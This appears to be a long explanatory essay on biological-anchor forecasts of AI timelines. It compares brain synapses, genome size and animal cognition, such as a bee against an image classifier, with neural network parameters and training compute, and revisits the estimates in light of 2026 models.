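The formula is hard to reconcile with how quickly people learn. Even with the short horizon, the calculation above requires about 2 × 10¹⁶ subjective seconds of experience, or 660 million years, while people reach their peak productivity after about 32 years by Cotra's own estimate. She replied that babies may be born with knowledge supplied by evolution, such as a sense of what faces look like, and that existing networks do learn slowly. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text. She gave only a 5% probability that the computation a brain does while growing up is the right guide to training compute.

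In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes relays another explanation from the researcher Carl Shulman. A network the size of a brain might learn best from millions of years of experience, but early humans didn't live nearly that long, so people would have more capacity than they can fill in a lifetime. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference, partly because he thinks the brain stores much less than its size suggests.

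### Are synapses like parameters?

Whether a brain is comparable to a network with one parameter per synapse depends partly on how much information each synapse stores. Carlsmith collected estimates ranging from a quarter of a bit to about five bits, and one study suggests that some synapses may have only two distinguishable strengths, which would be one bit. Across that range, 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses could hold between 9 and about 190 terabytes. A model with as many parameters, at 16 bits each, would take up 600 terabytes. Trained networks can be compressed, so the real difference in capacity may be smaller.

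Byrnes got a far lower figure by estimating how much an adult has learned. He guessed that at least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, mainly stores the kind of knowledge that a 2022 language model also had. He thought that knowledge would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. Scaled up to the whole cortex, this is 10¹¹ bits, or about 10 GB, which is 0.001 bits per synapse. As a check, he calculated that a person would store 10 GB by permanently retaining 100 bits every second for 25 years, which he considered a lot.

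In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 GB, after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He also acknowledged that he had confused the amount of information a brain holds with the amount it could hold. This confusion explains much of the apparent conflict with Carlsmith's figures, which concern how finely a single synapse can vary. A brain could have room for many terabytes and use very little of it.

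Byrnes's estimate depends on a loose comparison between language models and the cortex. The AI writer Jacob Cannell objected that people can do more than language models, so they are unlikely to store less information. Byrnes answered that people's main advantage is working out how to do unfamiliar things, which doesn't require much stored information. His estimate is therefore possible but poorly supported.

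Unlike a dense network, a brain also uses only a small share of its connections at once. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, only 1% to 10% of synapses would receive a spike in any tenth of a second. Carlsmith's estimate includes no FLOP for the idle ones. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, before counting the FLOP in each update. Byrnes points out that most memories also seem to lie dormant until something triggers them, as when a friend's hint brings back a school drawing you hadn't thought of for years. In these respects, a brain is closer to a mixture-of-experts model than to a dense one, so its synapse count corresponds better to total parameters and its FLOP/s to active parameters.

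Networks can also use one parameter in many places. A convolutional network, a common design for processing images, detects edges with the same few parameters at every position. The brain's visual cortex probably can't share connections like this. Byrnes describes it as hundreds of thousands of small units, each handling a tiny part of the visual field. Each unit would have to learn to detect edges separately, so a synapse count would include the same learned information many times.

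This can't account for all of the gap he found, because visual cortex makes up only about 18% of the neocortex, which is most of the cortex. He suggests that the rest arises because synapses have to do calculations as well as store information. If a brain needs one fact in 1,000 different calculations, it may need 1,000 synapses to hold it, whereas a computer can store the fact once and fetch it each time. If he is right, the number of synapses is a better measure of how many calculations a brain can do in parallel than of how much it has learned. That would support Cotra's decision to start from computation but weaken the step from computation to parameters.

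### The estimate in 2026

Models now do expert work in programming and mathematics with far fewer than 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training compute gives a rough idea of their size. At 20 tokens per parameter, Our World in Data's figure for GPT-6 Astra, 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, could train a dense model with about 2.8 trillion parameters, roughly a hundredth of Cotra's figure and below the bottom of her range. Astra probably has fewer active parameters than that, since developers now train smaller models for longer, though its total could be higher if it is a mixture-of-experts model. But a dense model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would have needed more than 11,000 times as much training compute at the same ratio.

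This doesn't show that Cotra's figure was wrong. She was estimating the size of a transformative model, and no model has yet had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She also assumed 2020 architectures and algorithms, and forecast improvements to them separately. If a much smaller model can do the same work in 2026, her framework counts that as algorithmic progress, so it is hard to use later models to test the size estimate on its own. Those models do show that the estimate was a poor guide to how large a network would have to be to do expert work.

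In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander concluded that the forecast's main problem was algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. She had also left out the growing length of training runs, though she had been close on how much companies would spend and how fast the price of computation would fall. Her forecast had put artificial general intelligence (AGI) around the 2050s, while most estimates at the time of the review ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

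Cotra based her estimate mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 network called AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not directly optimise for it as they could for a narrow benchmark. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her model.

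Alexander took his comparison from John Crox's 2025 review of a related model by Tom Davidson. Effective compute, which is computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, had grown by a factor of 10.7 per year, while the forecasts had assumed a factor of 3.6. With the corrected figures, Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2030 instead of 2043.

The growth rate mattered more than the size because its error compounds. Growth of 3.6 times per year makes up for a tenfold error in F and P in a little over three years, and growth of 10.7 times per year does so in less than two. The error from the growth rate multiplies by about three every year, so it passes 63-fold within four years and reaches almost 700-fold after six.

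Alexander does not list the brain-based size among the inputs that went wrong. He thinks the most plausible version of the forecast is a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, and says using it alone would barely change the result. He also thinks the brain-based estimates fit how far AI has come and how far it still seems to be from AGI. This is weak evidence because it relies partly on how close AGI feels. He leaves open whether the method worked or was lucky.

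Some critics had seen the problem earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, changed several of the report's inputs and got earlier dates. As Alexander recounts, Hobbhahn expected faster algorithmic progress and thought the model's results were too certain because it used single values for some of its most important inputs. The blogger Nostalgebraist had objected that the model, despite its many parts, really depended on one or two of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, distrusted the whole approach and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander doesn't think that has happened. Since 2024, though, models have improved by using more computation on each answer, so size is a less complete guide to how much computation an answer takes.

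### Bounding and pinpointing

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the note that released her report, Cotra described her estimates as "very much in flux". Her defenders argue that the method was not meant to predict a specific year. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. The method assumes that computation is the only major obstacle and that developers will train one huge model by trial and error, and he expected neither to be true. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he calls it a tool for informing forecasts rather than a complete forecast.

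Karnofsky used the report to judge which dates for transformative AI would be surprising. According to the report, by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain, even on tasks where each attempt takes an enormous amount of computation. Karnofsky gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by then and thought it would be mildly surprising if it had not. He gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, and said he would struggle to understand anyone who went above 50%. That upper limit now looks too low, since forecasts of AGI in 2030 are no longer unusual.

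Brain-based size estimates also work better as bounds, for the reason Carlsmith's bridge example illustrates. We can learn from a brain that a certain size is enough, but not how much smaller a system could be. The estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters appears to have held as an upper bound on what expert work needs, since about 100 times fewer seem to have been enough.

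## Using the genome as a measure of size

To estimate the brain's computation, a forecaster has to guess how much computation each synapse performs. The genome is easier to measure because biologists have already sequenced it. Cotra based another of her estimates on the genome and got a parameter count about 400,000 times smaller than the one she derived from the brain's computation. This is the clearest use of description length in an AI forecast. It uses the number of bits in the instructions for growing a person as a proxy for the size of a network that could do a person's work.

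### From base pairs to megabytes

DNA is a chain of chemical units of four kinds, written A, C, G and T. It has two strands, but each unit pairs with a fixed partner on the other strand, so the second strand adds no information. A base pair therefore has four possible values, which takes two bits to record. One set of human chromosomes has about 3 billion base pairs:

3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes, or 750 MB

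One set of human chromosomes holds about 750 MB of data, about half a percent of the size of Chinchilla's 140 GB file. Most human cells carry two sets, one from each parent, for a total of 1.5 GB. Because the two sets are nearly identical, a compressed file of both would be only slightly larger than a file of one.

The shortest description of the sequence is smaller than 750 MB because the genome contains many repeated stretches. Cotra still had the impression that the number was "not very uncertain", and she found the idea of information in the genome much less fraught than that of brain FLOP/s.

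### The genome anchor

Cotra assumed that a transformative model would have about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, or 7.5 × 10⁸. It would do 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, the same as in her brain-based estimates. She reasoned that evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into large brains, rather than through all possible large brains, and that researchers might be able to do the same.

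Natural selection acts on a genome through the outcome of a whole life, so Ajeya Cotra's genome anchor assumes that each data point in training lasts between 1 and 32 subjective years. Its median estimate for training compute is about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, compared with 10³⁸ for the long-horizon version of her neural network anchor. Nearly all of the difference comes from the parameter count.

Equating one parameter with one byte of the genome is a loose choice. It assumes eight bits per parameter, and at the common 16 bits the same genome would correspond to only 375 million parameters. The difference hardly matters to the forecast, which allows for an error of about a thousandfold in either direction.

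She gave two readings of the anchor and doubted both. In the first, researchers could design a transformative model with about 750 million parameters after two to five years of trying. The model would do about 13 million FLOP per parameter every subjective second, against at most 1,000 for an ordinary network. Researchers can build an ordinary network with little insight into how brains work, because training fills in the details. With so few parameters, they would have to supply much of the design themselves, which is closer to writing a conventional program. She also thought researchers would already be doing this if it were easy, because it would save them a lot of computation. Even if some setting of the 750 million parameters produced a good model, nobody knew whether standard training methods could find it.

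On the second reading, the model is an ordinary network with hundreds of trillions of parameters, and the genome only indicates how much of its training has to be slow. Most data points could be short, like predicting the next word, and only about as many as a 750-million-parameter model needs would have to last for years. She found this reading more plausible but saw no strong reason to prefer the genome to other ways of setting that number. She gave the anchor 10% of the weight in her forecast.

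### The mouse test

Her main evidence against both readings came from mice. A mouse's genome is about as long as a human's, so this proxy makes the two about the same size, even though a human brain has at least 100 times as many synapses. If 750 million parameters are enough to describe a person, they are also enough to describe a mouse, whose brain takes far less computation to run.

Cotra applied this to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. She guessed that it needed to be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, and chose 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, a tenth of her figure for a mouse. Each data point would be an hour of play. The first two columns below follow her calculations. The third uses the genome's parameter count but takes the number of data points from the same scaling law as the first.

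| | Ordinary network | Genome-sized, one data point per parameter | Genome-sized, her scaling law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per subjective second | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| Seconds per data point | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Parameters | 3 billion | 750 million | 750 million |
| Data points | 65 billion | 750 million | 21 billion |
| Training FLOP | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Cost at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar | $230 million | $2.7 million | $77 million |

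She rounded the first cost to $200 million and listed the second as $2.25 million. She wasn't surprised that nobody had spent $200 million on a model that learns video games. But several groups had tried to build models that learn new skills quickly, and they could easily afford a couple of million dollars. None had succeeded by 2020, which she called substantial evidence against the anchor.

The third column weakens that conclusion. Most of the gap between $230 million and $2.7 million comes from switching to one data point per parameter. She had used her scaling law for the genome anchor, and with that law the genome-sized model costs $77 million, a third as much as the ordinary network. It is much less surprising that nobody had spent that much on playing games.

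### Learning new games in 2026

The premise that no model can learn games this way held until the middle of 2026. The ARC Prize foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test has 135 hand-built games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls, rules and goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models. They often noticed what a single action did but failed to infer a rule from it, and they mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris or Breakout.

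Scores then rose from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in early July to 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 later that month, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with about 500 members of the public, who spent around ten minutes on each game. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra achieved that result using OpenAI's own system for carrying the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When Astra could keep only the notes it wrote, its best score was 62.7%.

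These games are turn-based and follow fixed rules, so they are narrower than the situations a mouse faces. But they match the skill Cotra described, so the absence of such a model no longer counts against the genome anchor.

The new models don't support the anchor either, because they are far bigger than it predicts. Our World in Data's estimate of Astra's training compute is about 3,500 times the mouse test's figure and 40 times the figure for an ordinary network. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports, citing Kaplan's December post, that most of Anthropic's recent models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many considerably less, though a reply suggests that the strongest may be exceptions. That ceiling is still 370 times the mouse test's figure. Developers train these models for much more than games, so the comparison shows only that this much compute was enough, not that it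 was necessary.

The smallest successful model of known size is also much larger than a genome. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard with an open model of 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single graphics card. None of its parameters changed in response to the test games, and it learned each game by keeping files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Before compression, the model had about 235 times the 750 million parameters that the genome anchor allows. Nobody appears to have shown that a model that small can do the same.

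### Parameters or learning algorithm?

A more basic objection is that the anchor compares the genome with the wrong part of an AI system. An adult's abilities come partly from decades of learning, which is stored in the brain, not in DNA. Identical twins have almost the same genome, but one may speak Mandarin while the other doesn't. A parameter count based on genome size leaves out this learned information.

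On this rival reading, the genome corresponds to the code a developer writes before training. That code sets the architecture, the rule for updating parameters, and settings such as the learning rate. The synapses of an adult brain correspond to the trained parameters, and a lifetime of experience corresponds to one training run. The code for training a language model can be thousands of times smaller than the model it produces, so we should expect a genome to be far smaller than a brain.

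*Biological bounds on requirements for human-level AI* treats the size of the genome as an upper limit on the complexity of the human learning algorithm, and says that Cotra's version of the genome anchor "makes no sense to me". The post also acknowledges that knowing a fairly simple algorithm exists tells us almost nothing about how hard it is to find, because a 750 MB program is one of 2 to the power of 6 billion possible files of that length.

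The two readings lead to very different forecasts. On Cotra's reading, training has to find 750 million parameters by testing each attempt over years of experience. On the rival reading, the slow search covers only the design, and training fills in the rest within a single lifetime. Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP over 32 years. If developers needed 10 to 100 full runs to find a design that works, the total would be 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, which is within the range of training runs in 2026. In her own lifetime-based estimate, Cotra multiplied by about 1,000 to allow for artificial learning being less efficient than a child's. Applying the same factor here would raise the total to at most 10²⁹ FLOP, still less than a ten-thousandth of the genome anchor's median.

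Both readings are probably partly right, because animals are born with some abilities as well as the capacity to learn. The rival reading seems closer to the truth for people, who learn most of what makes them useful at work.

### Does the genome contain the whole design?

Even treating the genome's size as a limit on the size of the learning algorithm assumes that the DNA contains the whole design. A genome does nothing without a cell to read it, and a mammal's genome also needs a womb. Putting the full DNA of a small dinosaur into an ostrich egg would probably not produce a dinosaur. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the cell is the computer that runs the program, and for a program of only 750 MB, the choice of such an unusual computer may matter.

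One reply is that the cell's machinery can't supply much of the design. Protein folding is very hard to calculate, but that doesn't make a random stretch of DNA code for a useful protein. Similarly, if a computer game generates landscapes from a starting number, you would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ numbers to find a particular arrangement that takes 100 bits to specify. The same applies to innate wiring. An animal that is short of food burns less energy to keep warm, which depends on a specific connection between groups of neurons. Many similar connections would be harmful, so specifying the right one takes up space in the genome.

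Another, weaker reply is that a single type of womb can produce all the variety of a species, so the information must be in the DNA. This shows where the differences between people come from, but the information all people share could still lie partly in the egg. However, much of the egg's machinery is made from instructions in the mother's genome, so counting it separately would mostly count the same information twice.

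The environment is a larger gap in this measure, because learning adds useful information in a way that protein folding doesn't, and evolution can rely on it. The genome can produce a fear of snakes without containing a detailed description of one if it contains a rough cue for noticing snakes and a tendency to fear whatever nearby adults fear. It could also contain instructions for reusing circuits that the brain builds through experience. In both cases, a few bits of DNA produce a complicated result because the world reliably supplies the rest. Chance events during growth add more detail to each brain, though little of it is useful.

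The genome gives a reasonable upper limit on how much information evolution had to specify, apart from some uncertainty about how much the cell adds, but not on how much an adult brain contains. A description of the brain would have to include the genome and everything the person has absorbed, just as a trained network can be described by its code, random seed and all its training data.

### The genomic bottleneck experiment

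Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much ability a small set of instructions can give a much larger network before the network learns anything. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* can hold 200 million bits, which is enough to list the connections among its 302 neurons, since only about 90,000 are possible. Listing the connections in the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, 100,000 to a million times more than the human genome can hold. Yet many animals with large nervous systems can do complicated things soon after birth.

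In the experiment, one small network represents the genome and generates the parameters of a large one. Every neuron in the large network has a label made of binary digits. The small network takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair generates the whole large network.

For a network that reads handwritten digits, each label had ten binary digits. A label for an input neuron gave the row and column of its pixel, and the 800 neurons in the middle layer were simply numbered. Training alternated between the two networks:

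1. Train the large network briefly on images.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's parameters.
3. Move the large network's parameters to the values the small one generates, and start again.

After 500 rounds, the team tested the large network using only the generated parameters. CIFAR-10, the other task in the table, is a set of colour photographs in ten categories. Random guessing scores 10% on both tasks.

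| Task | Large network's parameters | Small network's parameters | Compression | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92 times | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 361 times | 56% | 89% |

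Shuffling the generated parameters of the digit network reduced accuracy to chance, so the small network had stored which connections matter, not just the typical range of strengths. In the video game BeamRider, performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. A simulated running cheetah, controlled by a network of only 6,092 parameters, did well at 4.9-fold compression and somewhat worse beyond that.

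The ratios partly reflect how many parameters the large networks didn't need. Shuvaev and colleagues mention that standard methods can often remove 90% of a network's parameters with little loss. A 322-fold reduction in parameters is therefore less than a 322-fold reduction in the information the task requires.

The head start also didn't make the networks learn faster. On CIFAR-10, a compressed network began at a higher accuracy and then improved along the same curve as a network that had reached that accuracy from a random start.

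Transferring generated parameters to a new task had mixed results. Parameters generated for handwritten digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. Parameters generated for CIFAR-10 helped with photographs of house numbers, and worked as well as copying the full trained network, despite coming from 92 times fewer numbers. When only the first layer was transferred, the generated version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for the copied one. Transferring only the last two layers was worse than starting from scratch. Early layers seem to hold general features of images, and compression may keep those while dropping details of the first task.

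The clearest sign that compression can improve what a network learns came from the simulated cheetah. Networks trained without compression often moved it in odd ways, such as sliding it along upside down. The compressed networks made it run normally, and they adapted to a 50% increase in gravity much faster than copies of the uncompressed networks did.

This gives some support to Cotra's idea that a compact description can produce a large, capable network. However, her first reading requires about 400,000 times fewer parameters than an ordinary network that uses the same computation, and the best result here was about 3,500 times fewer, on a simple game. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, Alexei Koulakov, one of the study's senior researchers, says that the cortex can hold about 280 terabytes, which implies a 400,000-fold compression that technology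 can't yet match.

Larger networks might compress further. Doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label, so the smallest possible generating network grows very slowly. Labels for the 10¹⁰ neurons of the cortex would need 34 digits. It is unknown whether a network generated this way would still perform well, because the small generating network also has to store whatever the task requires.

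The experiment is less encouraging about compute, because the team had to train the large network again in every round. For CIFAR-10, each of the 500 rounds included ten full passes through the training images. The final network took a lot of compute to find even though its description was compact. The genome anchor assumes that a compact description keeps training compute low, since it calculates the amount of training data from the number of parameters in that description.

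### Genome size across species

Genome length is not a reliable measure of how complicated an organism is, because it puts only the simplest species in a sensible order.

| Organism | Base pairs | Size at two bits each |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* (a bacterium) | 5 million | 1.25 MB |
| *C. elegans* (a worm) | 100 million | 25 MB |
| Pufferfish | 400 million | 100 MB |
| Mouse | 2.7 billion | 675 MB |
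| Human | 3 billion | 750 MB |
| Onion | 16 billion | 4 GB |
| Australian lungfish | 43 billion | 11 GB |

An onion has five times as much DNA as a person, and a lungfish has about 100 times as much as a pufferfish. Biologists call this mismatch between genome size and complexity the C-value paradox. Much of the extra DNA consists of sequences that copy themselves into new places in the genome, often without benefiting the organism. A forecaster who used the lungfish genome as the anchor would get a model with 11 billion parameters.

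Counting only the DNA that does something would be better, but biologists disagree on what qualifies. The ENCODE project, which set out to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, found biochemical activity in about 80% of it. That includes any stretch that cells copy into RNA or that certain proteins attach to, whether or not this is of any use to the organism. Researchers who count only sequences that natural selection has preserved get about 8%. The first definition gives 600 MB and the second 60 MB.

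The 8% figure is the better guide to how much design the genome contains. A child is born with roughly 70 new mutations. If changes to 80% of the genome could do harm, more than 50 of those mutations would fall in that portion, and selection would have difficulty removing the damage as fast as it built up. If the portion were 8%, only about six would fall there.

Part of that 60 MB is for building livers and bones, and there is no agreed way to isolate the brain's share. Cotra acknowledged that a more careful version of the anchor would have to estimate that share. Her thousandfold margin covers any plausible estimate, but it runs from 750,000 parameters, a little more than the digit-reading network above, to 750 billion, over four times as many as GPT-3.

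## Comparing animals and networks of similar size

Genome length is a poor guide to what an animal can do. Brain size might be a better one, and researchers can check this by giving animals and networks similar tasks. Cotra relied on such a comparison in her brain-based estimate. She claimed that image classifiers were about as good as bees at visual tasks and used about as much computation. Eleni Shor, then an intern at Open Philanthropy, tested that claim in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?* (2021), posted under the name guicost.

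### A bee and an image classifier

Shor needed a task that researchers had already given to both bees and networks, and chose few-shot image classification. In this task, the classifier sees only a few labelled examples of each category and then labels new pictures. The task is called five-way one-shot when there are five categories and one example of each.

The bee results come from *Grouping of visual objects by honeybees* (Zhang, Srinivasan, Zhu and Wong, 2004). Bees flew through a three-chamber maze, passing a sample picture on the way in and then seeing four pictures on the far wall: a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. A tube next to the picture that matched the sample led to sugar water. Each bee made about 80 rewarded visits over three days. The experimenters kept moving the correct picture, and they ran a control with four identical pictures to rule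 out smell.

They then showed the bees new pictures from the same four categories, none of which exactly matched the sample. The bees chose the right category about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, although their training had rewarded only exact matches. They did no better when an exact match was available. Shor attributed this to poor image quality, because each picture would have looked about 20 pixels wide from where the bees made their choice. The bees still got sugar for correct choices during the tests, so they may have learned a little from the tests themselves.

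For the network, Shor used a design from *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019). A convolutional network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a simple linear classifier uses those numbers to separate the categories. Only the linear classifier needs refitting for a new task. The full system scored 72.8%, compared with 20% for guessing, on five-way one-shot tasks made from CIFAR-FS, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. Lee and colleagues had first trained this version on 48,000 photographs from 80 other categories.

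A four-way task is easier than a five-way one, so Shor estimated that the bees' 60% would correspond to about 55% with five options. The network therefore did better, though the bees' task may have been harder because two of their four categories were similar-looking flowers. Other networks scored up to about 90% on the same test, but Shor chose the one whose performance was closest to the bees' in order to compare how much computation each used.

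### Counting the computation

Shor applied Carlsmith's method for the human brain to the bee, assuming that bee neurons work like human ones. A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses.

- Synapses: 10⁹ × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOP per spike = 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s
- Neurons deciding when to fire: 10⁶ × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10¹⁰ FLOP/s
- Whole brain: about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s
- The third of the brain that handles much of vision and learning: about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s
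- Five seconds per choice: 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

The five-second figure is a guess. About ten bees made two visits each in ten minutes, which allows at most 30 seconds per visit, and choosing a picture takes only part of a visit.

Shor estimated the network's computation from ResNet-18, a similar design with 18 layers that needs about 5 × 10⁸ FLOP for a picture 112 pixels wide. Lee's network has 12 layers and takes pictures 32 pixels wide, so Shor multiplied the figure by 12/18 for depth and by (32/112)² for area. That gives about 3 × 10⁷ FLOP. (The post uses 122 instead of 112 and gets 2 × 10⁷.) By these estimates, the bee used about 1,000 times as much computation as the network.

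Shor remarked that counting directly from the network's description would probably be more accurate, but didn't know how to do it. Lee and colleagues give the details needed for this count. The network has four blocks of three convolutional layers, and it halves the picture's width and height after each block. Each layer applies a set of 3-by-3 filters at every position in the picture, so the number of multiplications in a layer is positions × 9 × input channels × filters. Each multiplication comes with an addition.

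| Block | Positions | Filters per layer | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 × 32 | 64 | 77 million |
| 2 | 16 × 16 | 160 | 142 million |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 320 | 147 million |
| 4 | 4 × 4 | 640 | 147 million |

The total is about 514 million multiplications and as many additions, or 10⁹ FLOP per picture. This is around 50 times Shor's estimate, so the bee used about 20 times as much computation as the network, not 1,000 times.

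Most of the difference comes from resolution. ResNet-18 shrinks the picture to a quarter of its width and height before its main layers begin. Lee's network keeps the picture at full size for its first block, so its layers cover 16 times as many positions. Its later layers also have more filters. In addition, the figure for ResNet-18 appears to count a multiplication and an addition as one operation.

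The factor of 20 is very uncertain. A bee looks at a sample and four options before it chooses, so a network doing the same job would have to process five pictures, but at the bees' lower resolution it would need only about 40% as much computation per picture. Together, these adjustments reduce the factor to about 10. The factor depends far more on which values are chosen from Carlsmith's ranges. The bee's choice takes about 3 × 10⁸ FLOP with all the low values, which is less than the network needs for one picture, and nearly 2 × 10¹² FLOP with all the high values.

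### What else a bee can do

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the comparison was unfair to the bee. You should expect a network built for one task to be more efficient at it than an animal that evolved to do many. A bee also uses its eyes to detect movement and judge distance, and it may cope with unfamiliar kinds of pictures that the network could not. A bee that recognises the right picture might also fly elsewhere because it wants to do something else, in which case 60% understates how well it can classify.

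Shor had already said that the bee's other abilities were probably the largest source of bias in the comparison, but didn't know how to correct for them. Shah suggested adjusting the conclusion by a factor of about 50 to account for this, which he called a rough guess. A transformative model would then need about 20 times less computation than a human brain, instead of 1,000 times less. He also expected the bias to be smaller for transformative tasks, since those probably require a broad understanding of the world.

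When Shor used a factor of 1,000 in Cotra's forecast, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor advised readers to move the date only to 2045, and Shah arrived at about the same date with his factor of 20.

Shah's figure of 20 and the recount's figure of 20 come from different corrections. Shah started from 1,000 and divided by 50 to allow for the bee's other abilities, while the recount only corrects the arithmetic. Applying his factor of 50 to the recounted figure would put the bee slightly ahead of the network. The comparison would then give no reason to expect transformative AI sooner than Cotra did. It would fit her original claim that bees and image classifiers are roughly comparable, but the uncertainties are so wide that many other results would fit it too.

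Shah's objection also covers abilities that bees have shown in other experiments. A review by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes bees that learned to pick a shape above or below a line with about 75% accuracy, against 50% by chance. Bees trained to match smells could then match colours. Lee's network could do neither task without new training.

A task can also be easier than it sounds. Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018) filmed bees solving the above-and-below problem in *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*. The bees flew in a fixed pattern and inspected the parts of each picture in turn, so they could succeed by telling simple patterns apart, without any concept of "above". If we don't know how an animal solves a task, we can't tell how much of its brain's computation the task requires.

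Bees had one clear advantage in that they needed much less training. They learned the matching task from four pictures in about 80 visits, while the network needed tens of thousands of photographs. Shor thought evolution might have supplied some of the knowledge the bees didn't get from training. One reader of the post added that the study counts only the computation for running the network, while most of the computation goes into training it.

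### One scale for brains and networks

Jacob Cannell proposed a scale in 2022 that counts training for both. He argued that the capability of the best brains and networks roughly follows what he called cumulative optimisation power:

P = C × T

C is the computation a system does in each step, and T is the number of steps it has learned from. For a network, P is its training compute. For an animal, Cannell multiplied the number of synapses by 100 operations per second and the time the animal takes to mature. A honey bee has 10⁹ synapses and matures in about 10⁶ seconds, or 12 days, so its P is 10⁹ × 100 × 10⁶ = 10¹⁷ operations.

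The formula assumes that the system divides its resources sensibly, with enough capacity for the data it learns from. Cannell measured both in bits. Capacity (N) is the number of synapses or parameters multiplied by the bits each one holds, which he took to be about five for a synapse and 16 or 32 for a parameter. Data (D) is everything the system takes in while learning, which for an animal is mostly what its eyes send to the brain. He expected N and D to be roughly proportional.

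These are some of his entries. AlexNet is the 2012 image classifier, and VPT is a network that OpenAI trained to play Minecraft from 70,000 hours of recorded play.

| System | P (operations) | N (bits) | D (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (worm) | 10¹¹ | 10⁵ | 10⁸ |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ |
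| VPT | 5 × 10²² | 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10¹² | 5 × 10¹² |
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10²³ | 2 × 10¹² | 10¹³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ |

The order looks sensible. Cannell extended the trend in training compute to predict when networks would match each animal. He expected them to reach the level of bees between 2012 and 2016, ravens between 2016 and 2024, and people between 2026 and 2032. He gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 2032.

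This forecast has held up better than Cotra's median in the 2050s. Its weakness is that networks now far exceed the human entry. Our World in Data's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 90 times Cannell's figure for a person, yet Astra is not transformative by Cotra's definition. Cannell allowed for this by treating P as a limit on capability and expecting that some new algorithms would also be needed.

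### How well the scale fits

Cannell had no test scores for most of the comparisons, so he ranked the animals by what most people would agree on. He conceded that comparing specialised networks with one another was mostly meaningless. Ranking by agreement is good enough to put a worm below a person, because their P values differ by a factor of 10¹⁴. Closer comparisons depend on details. For example, he gave ravens a P value about ten times that of cats, mostly because ravens take five times as long to grow up, though they have less than twice as many neurons.

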